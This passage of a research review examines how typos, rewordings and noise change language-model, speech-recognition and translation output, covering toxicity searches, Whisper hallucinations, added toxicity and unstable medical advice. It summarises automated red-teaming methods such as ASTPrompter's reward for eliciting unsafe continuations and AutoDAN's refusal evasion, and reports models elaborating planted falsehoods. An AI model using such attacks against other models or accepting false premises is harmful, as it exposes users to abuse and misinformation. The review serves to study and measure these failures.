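*ToxSearch* also provides the most direct evidence on typing errors. Adding them to a prompt lowered the reply's toxicity score by 0.07 on average, about as much as paraphrasing did. Every other kind of change also lowered the average, and the search made progress only by keeping the rare changes that raised the score. Luck again explains part of the decline, because the search mostly changed prompts that had already scored well. Still, only 3% of attempts with typing errors produced a prompt that joined the top group, compared with about 6% of attempts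 that swapped in synonyms or antonyms.

Both methods start from sets of harmful questions, such as how to break into a restricted network, and neither preserves the original question's meaning. In one example from *ToxSearch*, a question about how to avoid being manipulated in a business deal becomes one about how to manipulate someone. Such changes show how far a hostile user could push a model, but if the model gives a more toxic answer to a more harmful question, the change in wording alone did not cause it.

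### Fluent or effective?

Because gibberish is easy to filter out, a tester may prefer prompts that are both effective and natural. Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, built that preference into the search. They trained an attacking model to add a line to a harmless Reddit conversation, which the target model then continued. The attacker's reward was

$$R = \alpha\, u(s') + \zeta\, u(a, s') + \gamma\, \frac{\log P(a \mid s)}{\text{length of } a}$$

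Here *s* is the conversation so far, *a* is the attacker's line and *s′* is the target's continuation. The function *u* is Llama Guard's probability that the text is unsafe. The last term, weighted by γ, rewards lines that the target would likely have written itself. In training, the attacker writes two lines at each turn, the target continues both, and the attacker learns to prefer the line with the higher reward.

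The table compares *ASTPrompter* with four other sources of added text, after three turns with Llama 3.1 8B as the target. Lower perplexity means more natural text.

| Source of the added text | Average log-perplexity | Unsafe continuations |
|---|---|---|
| *ASTPrompter* | 3.67 | 39.0% |
| Model trained on RealToxicityPrompts | 3.53 | 7.4% |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier automated attack | 4.42 | 5.7% |
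| Hostile prompts written by people | 4.28 | 3.0% |
| Untrained copy of the target | 3.07 | 2.6% |

The untrained copy is a useful control because it shows how often an ordinary conversation turns unsafe without an attack. *ASTPrompter* raised that rate fifteenfold. Its text was less natural than the control's, with about 1.8 times the perplexity, but more natural than AdvPrompter's.

When Hardy and colleagues varied γ to give less weight to naturalness, the prompts became stranger and drew more unsafe continuations. Yet when they sorted the prompts by perplexity, the more natural ones succeeded more often, as they did with the other methods. The two findings are compatible because an attacker optimized only for success will drift into odd phrasing even though the oddness itself does not help. A line that fits the conversation is probably easier for a model to continue.

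The added lines were not all innocent. The attacker is also rewarded when its line and the target's reply are unsafe in combination, and Llama Guard judged 57.1% of these combinations unsafe, so in at least 18% of cases the exchange was unsafe although the target's own words were not. In one published example, the attacker's line is a leading remark rather than a typing error. It blames most terrorist attacks on a particular group, and the target goes on to call fear of that group understandable.

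The results come from a single training run and vary considerably. Llama Guard's average unsafe score for Llama's replies was 0.43 in the main experiment and 0.23 in a later one that again used an attacker trained on Llama. Attackers trained on Mistral 7B scored between 0.66 and 0.76 against all four models tested, while those trained on TinyLlama scored at most 0.07. All the targets were pre-trained models without safety training, and Llama Guard's "unsafe" label covers more than toxicity.

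### Toxic text and harmful compliance

Many toxicity tests use prompts that request abuse. *TriEval* (2026), a set of tests for language models, uses 30 prompts such as "Write a message telling someone they are worthless", and a judge model scores the toxicity of the replies from 0 to 1. A high score means that the model complied when it should have refused, which is little evidence of whether it would insult someone who asked for help with their homework.

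A method can be better at avoiding refusals and still draw less toxic text. In Corbo and colleagues' comparison, AutoDAN, an attack designed to get past refusals, produced the fewest refusals of any method, but its replies were much less toxic than *EvoTox*'s, presumably because a model can give forbidden help politely. Surface noise in a request can also weaken refusals, but that is evidence about harmful compliance and provides little evidence about toxicity.

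### Weaker evidence than for hallucination

The best studies of hallucination, such as Yu and colleagues' tests of GPT-5, reword questions that a model answers correctly, check that the meaning hasn't changed, and count the new errors. None of the toxicity studies rewords harmless questions and counts a current assistant's abusive replies. They test models without assistant training, or they use prompts that are already hostile or strings that only a search would find.

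The newest model tested in the studies that search for prompts is DeepSeek-V3, in a version from March 2025. There is no comparable failure rate for the frontier models of late 2026. Even small base models now rarely produce toxic text, so the rate of toxic replies to an innocent question with a few typing errors is probably far below 1%, and measuring it would require many thousands of replies.

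There is much stronger evidence that a determined attacker can make a model produce abuse. Gradient-guided searches have made safety-trained chat models output exact insults, and *EvoTox* needed only 50 fluent prompts and no access to the model's internals. Better examples of unintended toxic output come from outside chatbots, in translations that add toxic words and transcripts that contain violent sentences nobody spoke.

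## Where has imperfect input led to harmful text in real use?

The clearest cases of unintended harmful text come from speech transcription. Transcription programs have inserted violent or obscene words into transcripts of ordinary recordings, and social workers have found false reports of suicidal thoughts in automatic notes. Translation programs sometimes add insults that were not in the original, and typing errors or a change of tone can alter a model's medical advice, but most of the evidence in these two fields comes from tests rather than real use.

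### Sentences that nobody spoke

Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, chooses each token of a transcript based on the audio and the words it has already written. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) found that it sometimes added whole sentences that nobody had spoken.

Their recordings came from AphasiaBank, a research archive of interviews with people who have aphasia and with a control group. Aphasia is a language disorder, often caused by a stroke, that makes it harder to speak. The researchers cut the interviews of 437 people into 13,140 segments, averaging about ten seconds, and ran each one through Whisper twice in the spring of 2023. They looked for segments where the two transcripts differed and were longer than what the person had said, then checked these by hand. In 187 segments, or 1.4%, at least one transcript contained a hallucination.

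That figure counts a segment if either of its two transcripts was faulty. The 187 segments accounted for 312 faulty transcripts out of 26,280 in total, so the rate for a single run was about 1.2%. The method misses any invented sentence that was the same in both runs, so the true rate was probably somewhat higher.

Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the faulty transcripts harmful. The largest group, 19%, contained violence, sexual innuendo or demographic stereotypes. Invented names, relationships or health conditions appeared in 13%, and 8% imitated an authority, for example by thanking viewers or giving a web address. One speaker said that someone had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, and Whisper added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". About one in 440 of all transcripts fell in the first group. Much of that text would not meet the usual definition of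 toxic output, because a gruesome sentence need not insult or threaten anyone.

Hallucinations appeared in 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from the control group. Koenecke and colleagues think pauses are the main reason. Silence or very faint sound took up 41% of the aphasia recordings and 15% of the control group's, and a speech recogniser with no speech to transcribe may produce whatever text its training makes likely.

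Their regression only partly supports this explanation. It implies that the extra silence would raise the odds of a hallucination by about 28%, but people with aphasia also said fewer words per segment, which would lower the odds by about 20%. These effects nearly cancel out, so something else about aphasic speech may account for most of the gap.

The researchers also suggest that phrases such as "Thank you for watching!" came from online video. That seems likely, but the news report they cite is weak support. It described OpenAI using Whisper to transcribe YouTube videos to train GPT-4, which doesn't show that Whisper itself was trained on them.

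By December 2023, after an update, Whisper hallucinated on only 12 of the 187 segments. Chance can't explain the improvement, because 125 of those segments had produced hallucinations in both earlier runs. It is less clear how much Whisper improved on other audio. The researchers found one new hallucination in a random sample of 250 segments, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 2%.

They also ran the 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI and found no comparable hallucinations. They concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. However, they had chosen these segments because Whisper failed on them, and another system might fail on different ones.

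### Whisper and its rivals since 2023

Later researchers mostly tested recordings with no speech, where any text in the transcript is a hallucination. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) also added non-speech sounds to recordings of speech, and describes them as "accidental" adversarial examples because background noise can have the same effect as a deliberate attack.

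The measured rates vary widely with the choice of sounds. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Barański and colleagues, 2026) reports that Whisper large-v3, a later version, produced text for 40.3% of non-speech recordings. Much of it was harmless, such as fillers, applause markers and typical subtitle phrases. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.9% for the same model on a different set. Neither figure is comparable with the 1.2% for interviews, because somebody was speaking for most of the time in those recordings.

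Aparin and colleagues found that Whisper's internal activity differs between recordings that trigger a hallucination and those that don't. Adjusting that activity while the model was running cut the hallucination rate from 86.9% to 27.3% but slightly increased errors on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 80% with no loss of accuracy on speech. Both are research results, so a hospital or company running unmodified Whisper would not benefit from them.

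Many organisations still use Whisper. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) argues that Whisper's faults can also spread to other speech recognition models, because developers have trained some of them on its transcripts. One of these is Distil-Whisper, a smaller model. However, *Calm-Whisper* cites evidence that Distil-Whisper hallucinates less than Whisper on long recordings, so a model trained on Whisper's output does not necessarily inherit all its faults.

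The problem also affects systems from developers other than OpenAI. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on recognising whispered speech, tested three newer systems on recordings of noise. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of the files, and FunASR for 29.3%. A model trained to recognise when a signal was too uncertain to transcribe wrote text for only 4.5%.

In 2025, a car dealer in Scotland left a voicemail inviting a 66-year-old customer to an event. Apple's automatic transcript contained a question about whether she had "been able to have sex" and an obscene name for her, according to BBC News' *Grandmother gets X-rated message after Apple AI fail*. She was shocked at first but later found it funny.

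The BBC listened to the recording and confirmed that it was a normal business call. The caller had mentioned the "sixth" of March, which may explain the reference to sex. The insult appears where the caller had said "feel free to", just before "give me a call", so the program may have mistranscribed that phrase too. If so, the toxic and false words had a source in the audio, unlike the sentences Whisper invented. Peter Bell, a professor of speech technology at the University of Edinburgh, thought the phone line, background noise and the caller's scripted delivery had made the message hard to transcribe. He also asked why Apple had no safeguard against such output.

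### Automatic notes in clinics and social work

Mistakes matter more when they enter a medical or social care record. The Associated Press interviewed more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers who described Whisper making up text, and examined Whisper's use in hospitals (Fortune, 2024). Many clinics now use AI scribes, which record a consultation and write the notes.

In August 2026, Healthwatch England, which represents patients, reported that AI scribes were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that 27 of these products were in use and none was regulated as a medical device.

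Some AI transcription errors in social work could have changed how professionals treated someone. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 39 social workers from 17 local authorities, according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*. Global Government Forum's *Scribe and prejudice?*, an article based on the study, reports that social workers had caught serious mistakes, from "gibberish" around names to false reports of suicidal ideation.

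A false report of suicidal thoughts could lead to an unnecessary intervention, or make a reader distrust a person's own account. Social workers caught the errors described in the article, so they had a chance to correct them. CARE (2026), a British charity, goes further and says that such warnings have been reported in official records. It also says that 85 local authorities use these tools. A sample of 39 people can show that the errors happen but not how often.

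Errors can also arise without a faulty recording. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a study by Fox, Markham and colleagues, who ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribe programs. In one test consultation, the clinician suggested a rigid splint for the thumb, then decided on a wrist brace instead. The scribe recorded the splint as applied. A perfect transcript would still have included the splint, so the mistake lay in how the program handled the correction. People often revise what they say, and this kind of error would remain even if speech recognisers stopped inventing words.

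The person being recorded bears most of the risk in all these settings, but is often in a poor position to notice a mistake. A patient, for example, may never read the note, whereas a customer can see an obscene voicemail transcript and laugh at it.

### How one token can derail a translation

Researchers had seen machine translation systems produce text unrelated to their input well before Whisper existed. In 2018, Lee and colleagues inserted a random token into sentences that a system had translated well. Some of the new translations were fluent but had almost nothing to do with the original sentences.

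The test for these hallucinations uses BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a reference translation. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) set the thresholds at above 20 before the input was changed and below 3 afterward. A drop from 35 to 2 would therefore count as a hallucination, while a drop from 35 to 10 would mean a poor translation but would not count.

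That paper put the extra token at the start of the translation instead of in the source sentence. It then estimated how much each source word influenced the output and found that the model largely ignored the source while hallucinating. The model was continuing its own text, much as Whisper may do during a pause.

The damage from an inserted token depends on which token it is and where it appears. *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (2022) took 200 sentences that a model had translated well and inserted the placeholder token for words outside the model's vocabulary. The translations became much worse, especially when the placeholder came early in the sentence. Inserting "e", a common Romanian token, did less damage. Most current models split unfamiliar words into smaller pieces and rarely need such a placeholder, so a misspelt word should disrupt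 them less.

Hallucinated translations can also occur when nobody has altered the input. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, produced two common kinds by adding particular errors to the training data. One is unrelated to the source, and the other repeats a phrase over and over. They also found that hallucinations can become more frequent when developers train one system on another's translations, which gives some support to the concern about recognisers trained on Whisper's transcripts.

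*Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022) collected 3,415 human annotations of hallucinations and other translation faults. It proposes flagging a suspicious translation, generating several alternatives and keeping the one with the best score. The researchers used automatic detectors to find many of their examples, so the collection does not show how common hallucinations are in normal use.

A fluent mistranslation gives readers no sign that it is wrong, and people who use machine translation usually can't read the original to check. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) points out that a well-written hallucination may therefore misinform them.

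### Insults that were not in the original

*No Language Left Behind* (2022), from Meta's project to translate 200 languages, uses the term "added toxicity" for toxic words in a translation that have no counterpart in the source. If a system translated "My neighbour uses a wheelchair" using a slur for disabled people, the slur would make the translation both unfaithful and toxic, and a reader might blame the person who wrote the original.

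A translation system can produce harmful text in two ways. It may follow the source but choose an offensive word for "uses a wheelchair", which is a mistranslation. Or it may produce a sentence unrelated to the source, as in the hallucinations that Lee and colleagues induced, and that sentence may happen to contain abuse. Both count as hallucinations under the broad definition, which covers faithfulness errors, but translation researchers often reserve the term for the second.

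*Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022) measured added toxicity in translations of more than 472,000 English sentences about different groups of people into 164 languages. Depending on the language, between 0% and 5% of the translations contained it. The rates tended to be highest for languages with little training data, and for sentences about sexual orientation, gender and sex, or ability. People checked a sample from eight languages and confirmed that much of the added toxicity was real.

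The researchers also estimated how much the source influenced each translation. In 84% of the languages, this influence was significantly correlated with toxicity, which suggests that some of the toxic words were hallucinations in the narrow sense. With so many sentences, however, even a weak correlation can be statistically significant. The researchers recommend removing mistranslations from the training data as well as reducing hallucination, so they evidently consider both causes important.

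The study used clean sentences, so it doesn't measure the effect of typing errors. Noise can make a model ignore the source, and models that ignore the source seem more likely to add toxic words. I therefore expect noisy input to increase added toxicity, but this inference combines findings from separate experiments on different systems.

Developers can remove some of the toxic words automatically. Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues (2023), in *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation*, describe a method that detects toxicity absent from the source and corrects the output without retraining the translator. It removed 25% to 95% of this added toxicity, depending on the type of material and whether the system handled speech or text.

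Added toxicity is still a problem. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers 1,600 languages, introduced a new classifier to detect it and reports that users mind it more than the loss of toxic words from the original. Earlier detectors covered about 200 languages, so most of the others had no comparable check. The rates from 2022 describe older systems and could be too high for well-supported languages today. They provide little evidence about languages that those systems didn't cover.

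### How a patient's writing changes the advice

In medicine, false reassurance can do more harm than an insult. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether the way a patient wrote could change a model's advice when the medical facts stayed the same. They took about 200 messages, some from Reddit and some attached to cancer cases that GPT-4 wrote, and altered each in nine ways, including typing errors, extra spaces, a different gender and a more anxious or dramatic tone.

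GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a model specialised in medicine, each answered every version three times. Llama 3 8B then labelled each answer by whether it advised the patient to manage the problem at home, to see a clinician, or to get a test or other resource. Doctors' answers to some of the messages served as the standard.

Gourabathina and colleagues accounted for random variation by subtracting the change that occurred when they repeated the original message. The table gives the remaining increase in percentage points, averaged over the models.

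| Change to the message | Advice on managing at home changed | Wrongly advised to manage at home | Wrongly not advised to see a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Dramatic tone | 12.9 | 5.9 | 3.6 |

The 1.1-point figure for typing errors is not statistically significant. Dramatic language had the largest effect, but this effect is the hardest to interpret. Llama 3 8B rewrote those messages, making them 10% to 15% longer, and a more vivid description of a symptom might reasonably affect a doctor's decision. Extra spaces and lower-case letters carry no medical information, so their smaller effects are better evidence of a fault.

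The last two columns count changes in only one direction, so they can't show whether noise pushes models towards recommending less care or just makes their advice more random. If the advice became more random, some patients would wrongly lose a recommendation to see a clinician and others would wrongly gain one. Gourabathina and colleagues report that overall accuracy on these messages did not change, which fits the second explanation. They also caution that they are demonstrating instability and not a reliable effect in one direction. A random error can still be just as dangerous as a systematic one for a patient who needs urgent help.

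After the researchers added extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. The researchers found similar gaps when they removed all references to gender and grouped patients by the gender that the model guessed. People who write in a second language or have little experience with computers may also send messages with more writing mistakes, although this study simulated such patients instead of recruiting them.

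A second experiment used 1,333 exam-style cases, some presented as conversations between a simulated patient and the model. Typing errors lowered diagnostic accuracy by about 7%, as did nearly every other change. The average drops for seven alterations in four formats were all between 5.2% and 9.1%. Surprisingly, changing letters to lower case appeared to lower accuracy as much as misspelling words. A difference in how the researchers processed altered and original cases could produce a similar pattern, so I would put less weight on this result than on the smaller effects in the table.

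No patient acted on this advice, so the study measured risk rather than actual harm. The models it tested are also old. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) examines a question the first study left open, whether clinicians' decisions shift in the same way as models' when gender, style or format changes. Doctors respond to a patient's tone too, so a model would be less concerning if tone affected it no more than it affects them.

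ChatGPT Health, a newer health service for consumers that OpenAI launched in January 2026, has made serious mistakes even on input without noise. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* collected 960 responses to cases written by clinicians and found that the service underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. These results don't show whether typing errors still matter, but any test of such errors would have to compare its results with this already high error rate.

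### A planted falsehood is a false premise

Another group of medical studies tests how models respond to deliberately false details rather than noisy input. *Large Language Models Are Highly Vulnerable to Adversarial Hallucination Attacks* (2025) tested six models on 300 invented patient cases, each containing one made-up detail, such as a nonexistent laboratory test or disease. The researchers counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the false detail, which happened in 50% to 82% of answers, depending on the model and the instructions.

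They also tested a one-line warning that the information supplied might be inaccurate, according to *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, an announcement from their institution, Mount Sinai. The warning reduced the average rate from 66% to 44%, and from 53% to 23% for GPT-4o, the best model overall. Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference, so random sampling was not the cause.

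*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with GPT-5. Without the warning, the model accepted or elaborated on the false detail in 65% of runs, a higher rate than GPT-4o's. With the warning, the rate fell to 7.67%. GPT-5 could evidently question most of the false details but usually didn't without the warning.

A good model should ignore a typing error in the name of a real disease, because the correct answer is unchanged, but it should challenge a made-up disease, because that changes the content of the question. A model could therefore handle misspellings perfectly and still accept made-up diseases. The rates of 50% to 82% are not estimates of how often noise causes hallucinations, so they aren't comparable to the single-digit effects in *The Medium is the Message*.

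The warning may also have a drawback that this test can't detect. Every case contained a fabrication, so a model that treated all unfamiliar terms as fabricated would have scored well. In a clinic, most strange-looking terms are real, and a patient with a rare disease could be worse off if the model treated the disease's name as a mistake. Measuring this would require cases with rare but genuine terms.

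Other work also suggests that models tend to accept what users tell them. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, reports a study in which models went along with illogical medical requests although they had the knowledge to object. Further training improved their responses. In *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025), GPT-4o became less accurate when a prompt confidently stated a wrong opinion. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a larger study from 2026, with nine models and more than a million prompts, in which models also repeated false claims that the researchers had placed in realistic medical notes.

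Noise in a recording can create a false premise. If a scribe mishears one drug's name as another and nobody corrects the note, the next model to process that patient's record will get a clear statement that the patient takes the second drug, without the noisy recording it came from.

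## Why do small changes to the input have these effects, and what reduces them?

These failures have several causes. A typing error breaks a word into unfamiliar tokens, and the model has to reconstruct the word before it can use it. A wrong first token can commit a model to a false answer, and a familiar name can make it answer when it should decline. Most defences repair misspelt words or filter out odd text, so they do little against a fluent rewording, which contains neither.

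### How a typo splits a word

Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues asked models to name a word from its definition (*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, 2025). Given "a young swan", the model should answer "cygnet". "Young" is a single token, but the tokenizer splits the typo "youneg" into two tokens because no single token matches it.

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
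| a young swan | a / young / swan |
| a youneg swan | a / you / neg / swan |
| a young swan, split differently | a / y / oung / swan |

When "young" is mistyped as "youneg", the model receives the embeddings for "you" and "neg", neither of which has anything to do with youth. Some typos also produce tokens that the model has had little training on. In an example from *LiteToken* (2026), "asssembly" is split into "ass" and "sembly". Tokenizers build long tokens by joining shorter ones, and "sembly" is a leftover from that process that rarely appears in ordinary text.

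Models can often rebuild a broken word. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied this by splitting correctly spelt words in unusual ways. When they split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", Llama 2 7B predicted much the same next words as for the whole word, such as "technology". When they split it into "advance" and "d", which looks more sensible to a person, the model predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

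Busigin and Pinter looked for where the rebuilding happens using activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal activity from one run into another and measures the effect. They paired splits that end in the same token. For example, the model rebuilds "poor" from "po" + "or" but largely fails to rebuild "error" from "err" + "or". Copying the attention output of the second of the model's 32 layers from the successful run into the failed one closed 53% of the gap between them, on average. For pairs that begin with the same token, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", copying that output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the output of the feed-forward block, which processes each position separately, closed 53%. So attention carries information about the earlier piece to the last one, and the feed-forward block combines the two pieces.

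The researchers found the same division of labour in twelve models from eight families. This is good causal evidence because they intervened in the models' computation. However, they tested only correctly spelt words, and a typo also changes the letters.

*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) found that models similarly rebuild words when they receive text one character at a time, and showed that their later reasoning depends on the rebuilt words. Larger models do this better. When Zhuo and colleagues gave models school mathematics problems one character per token, accuracy fell from 58.9% to 24.0% for Qwen3 0.6B and from 82.8% to 69.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only by about five points for Llama 3.1 70B.

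Models seem to learn gradually to handle different ways of splitting the same text into tokens, although developers normally train them on only one. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) changed only the split in programming problems, so that "probable" might become "prob" and "able". This shifted the internal state of OLMo 2 7B, by an amount that shrank during training but never reached zero. Typing errors had a similar effect. The model failed more often on the resplit prompts at every stage, but its failures on both versions fell together, most sharply when its developers began training it to follow instructions.

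The finished model wrote correct programs more often from prompts with typos than from resplit prompts. An unusual split may therefore do at least as much harm as a typo, although the two changes may not have been equally severe.

Tsuji and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the misspelling from that of the split. They looked for neurons, units inside the model, that were more active on misspelt text than on clean text or correctly spelt text with the same number of tokens. They then switched off the 0.5% that responded most strongly. The table shows the accuracy of three Gemma 2 models. Each misspelt definition has one stray character in its most important word. Accuracy on clean text starts at 100% because the researchers kept only questions each model answered correctly.

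| Model | Clean text | Clean, "typo neurons" off | Misspelt text | Misspelt, random neurons off | Misspelt, "typo neurons" off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 84% | 86% | 87% | 73% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 93% | 93% | 96% | 90% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 96% | 95% | 94% | 91% |

Switching off these "typo neurons" reduced accuracy more than switching off random neurons did. But accuracy fell at least as much on clean text as on misspelt text, so the name is misleading. The neurons probably help to process words and grammar in general, as Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge.

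### What other perturbations change inside a model

*How Perturbations Propagate* tests four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models on Wikipedia text altered in six ways: random characters, keyboard errors, random tokens, random words, synonyms and shuffled tokens. Which change looks worst depends on the measure. At a rate of 30%, keyboard errors altered GPT-2's continuations more than random tokens did, with an average edit distance of 0.80 against 0.58, where 0 means identical text. But GPT-2 assigned a much lower probability to the text with random tokens.

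Random characters and keyboard errors appeared to disturb GPT-2's internal activity most. But the measure compares activity position by position, and a typo that splits a word into more tokens shifts every later token. Some of the apparent disturbance therefore comes from comparing mismatched tokens.

Several patterns differed between the two model families. Relative to clean text, random tokens made text more improbable for Qwen2.5 than for GPT-2, while shuffling had a larger effect on GPT-2. In all six models, token swaps chosen with gradients did more damage than random swaps at the same positions. Because the gradient search selected swaps to make the text improbable, the models' continuations, which it did not target, are better evidence of the damage. With up to 5% of tokens changed, the continuations' average edit distance was about 0.25 for chosen swaps and 0.18 for random ones. The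 damage therefore depends on which tokens replace the originals as well as on how many change.

Shimgekar and colleagues used attribution graphs to study how a single stray word affects the internal workings of three small models. These replace parts of a model with a more readable approximation made of "features", units that often respond to a recognisable word or idea. The graphs then estimate how much each feature influences the answer. The researchers called a feature "core" if its activity varied little between versions of a question with different added words, and "variant" if it varied a lot. On school science questions, adding a random word such as "banana" lowered the average activity of core features by 32% and raised that of variant features by 155%. The researchers suggest that stray words may redirect computation away from stable reasoning.

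The evidence for this is weak. The features were sorted by how much their activity varied, so variant features were bound to change more. Their influence on the answer, which was not used for the sorting, changed by similar amounts in each group, averaging 40% for core features, 45% for randomly chosen ones and 49% for variant ones. Some of the most active features just detected the added word, including one for "banana". Polite words also more than doubled the activity of variant features, although they reduced average accuracy by less than two points.

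A direct test would be to switch off the variant features and see whether the right answer returns. Without that test, the graphs show that internal activity changes with the input, but not that this change causes the errors. Shimgekar and colleagues themselves warn against treating the graphs as definitive causal explanations.

### Commitment to a wrong first token

A perturbation can ruin a long answer by changing only its first token. Each later token depends on the ones before it, and in most writing an explanation supports the statement it follows. So once a model has written a wrong option or a mistaken "No", it is more likely to write an explanation that supports it. In the reworded algebra question, for example, the model chose 8 and then produced false arithmetic to match.

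In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues asked models yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out, such as whether 9,677 is a prime number. GPT-4 wrongly answered no and gave its factors as 13 and 745, whose product is 9,685. When asked separately whether 13 divides 9,677, it correctly answered no. After a wrong first word, the models often wrote false explanations that they could recognise as false when asked separately. GPT-4 recognised 87% of its own false justifications in such checks, and ChatGPT recognised 67%.

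SECA, the search for harmful rewordings, exploits this by targeting only the letter of a wrong option. But a model doesn't always stick to a wrong start. LLaMA2 corrected itself after altered tokens made it attribute *Romeo and Juliet* to Charles Dickens.

Romanou and colleagues found that writing out the reasoning first, which gives the model something to base its answer on, corrected Claude Opus 4.5's answers about 2.4 times as often as it introduced new errors. But it did little to reduce the harm from noise in the input, which also made the written reasoning worse, according to a judge model. A model can misread a question in the first line of its reasoning and build on the mistake, just as it can defend a wrong option.

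### When a name seems familiar

Chat models can also decline to answer, and researchers at Anthropic found part of the mechanism that controls this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024 (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). Features linked to declining were active by default. When a question named someone well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features that respond to familiar names suppressed these default features, and the model answered. The default features stayed active for an invented name, Michael Batkin, and the model declined.

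When the researchers then artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model claimed that Batkin played chess. This intervention makes their causal evidence stronger than the evidence from the graphs of stray words. Ferrando and colleagues found similar features in Gemma 2 (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024) and could use them to make the model invent facts about unknown names or decline questions about known ones.

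The mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. When the Anthropic researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. It had apparently recognised his name but lacked enough information about his papers to answer correctly.

This might explain some failures under perturbed input. A misspelt name may no longer seem familiar, so the model declines a question it could have answered. A made-up disease with a plausible name may seem familiar enough that the model answers confidently. The warning that reduced such errors in clinical tests may work by strengthening the model's default of declining to answer. These links are speculative, because the studies of noisy and false input did not test for familiarity features.

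### Correcting the input

If broken words cause the errors, repairing them before the model answers should help. *Robustness of Prompting* (Mu, Chu and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that first corrects the question and then answers it, using automatically written instructions for both steps. The table shows GPT-3.5 Turbo's average accuracy on six sets of arithmetic problems. Its accuracy on the unaltered problems was 84.3%.

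| Change to the question | No defence | With correction and guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or shuffled letters | 77.5% | 82.2% |
| Look-alike characters | 76.0% | 82.3% |
| Words out of order | 78.4% | 80.2% |
| Words replaced by others that sound the same | 72.2% | 81.7% |
| Irrelevant information added | 58.9% | 74.0% |

Correction accounts for most of the gain on misspelt text. On three test sets with wrong letters, correction alone raised average accuracy from 72.1% to 76.5%, and the guidance for answering added only about one more percentage point.

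An ordinary spellchecker needs almost no computing power but is less reliable. It raised accuracy from 87.0% to 92.1% on one set of misspelt problems but lowered it from 89.2% to 86.4% on another. The program Mu and colleagues used corrects each word without using the rest of the sentence, so it can replace a misspelling with the wrong word.

Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo to correct the question and answer it in a single step lowered average accuracy on the same three sets to 68.7%, which was worse than attempting no correction. Zhuo and colleagues had better results with a single step. They used questions with an invisible character after each letter and told Qwen3 30B to remove the noise. Without a separate reasoning mode, its accuracy rose from 43.4% to 66.0%, and to 78.8% when they showed it an example of a question written out cleanly. Models that wrote out the clean question correctly usually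 solved it. With three invisible characters after each letter, however, accuracy stayed below 10%.

Stronger models have much less to gain from correction. On AQUA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, wrong letters lowered the accuracy of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, from 85.4% to 84.7%. Mu and colleagues' method lowered it further to 84.3%, a difference of one question. The method also used between 1,377 and 1,760 tokens per question in their test of token use, so it would be hard to justify for a model that already copes with typos.

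*LiteToken* removes leftover pieces such as "sembly" from the tokenizer's vocabulary. This barely affected how well models predicted ordinary text. Qwen3 8B's perplexity, for example, rose from 1.614 to 1.615.

None of these corrections is likely to stop a fluent rewording, because its spelling and grammar are already correct.

### Rejecting unusual text

A perplexity filter rejects any prompt that looks too improbable. Wang and colleagues found that it works well against gibberish but not against fluent text.

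A perplexity filter strict enough to block text altered by a gradient-guided search would also block much of the text that people have heavily mistyped. The figures in *How Perturbations Propagate* imply that GPT-2's perplexity on clean Wikipedia text was about 50. It rose to about 217 when a search designed to raise perplexity changed up to 5% of the tokens, and to about 368 when keyboard errors affected 5% of the characters, or more than a fifth of the words.

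### Declining when the first token is uncertain

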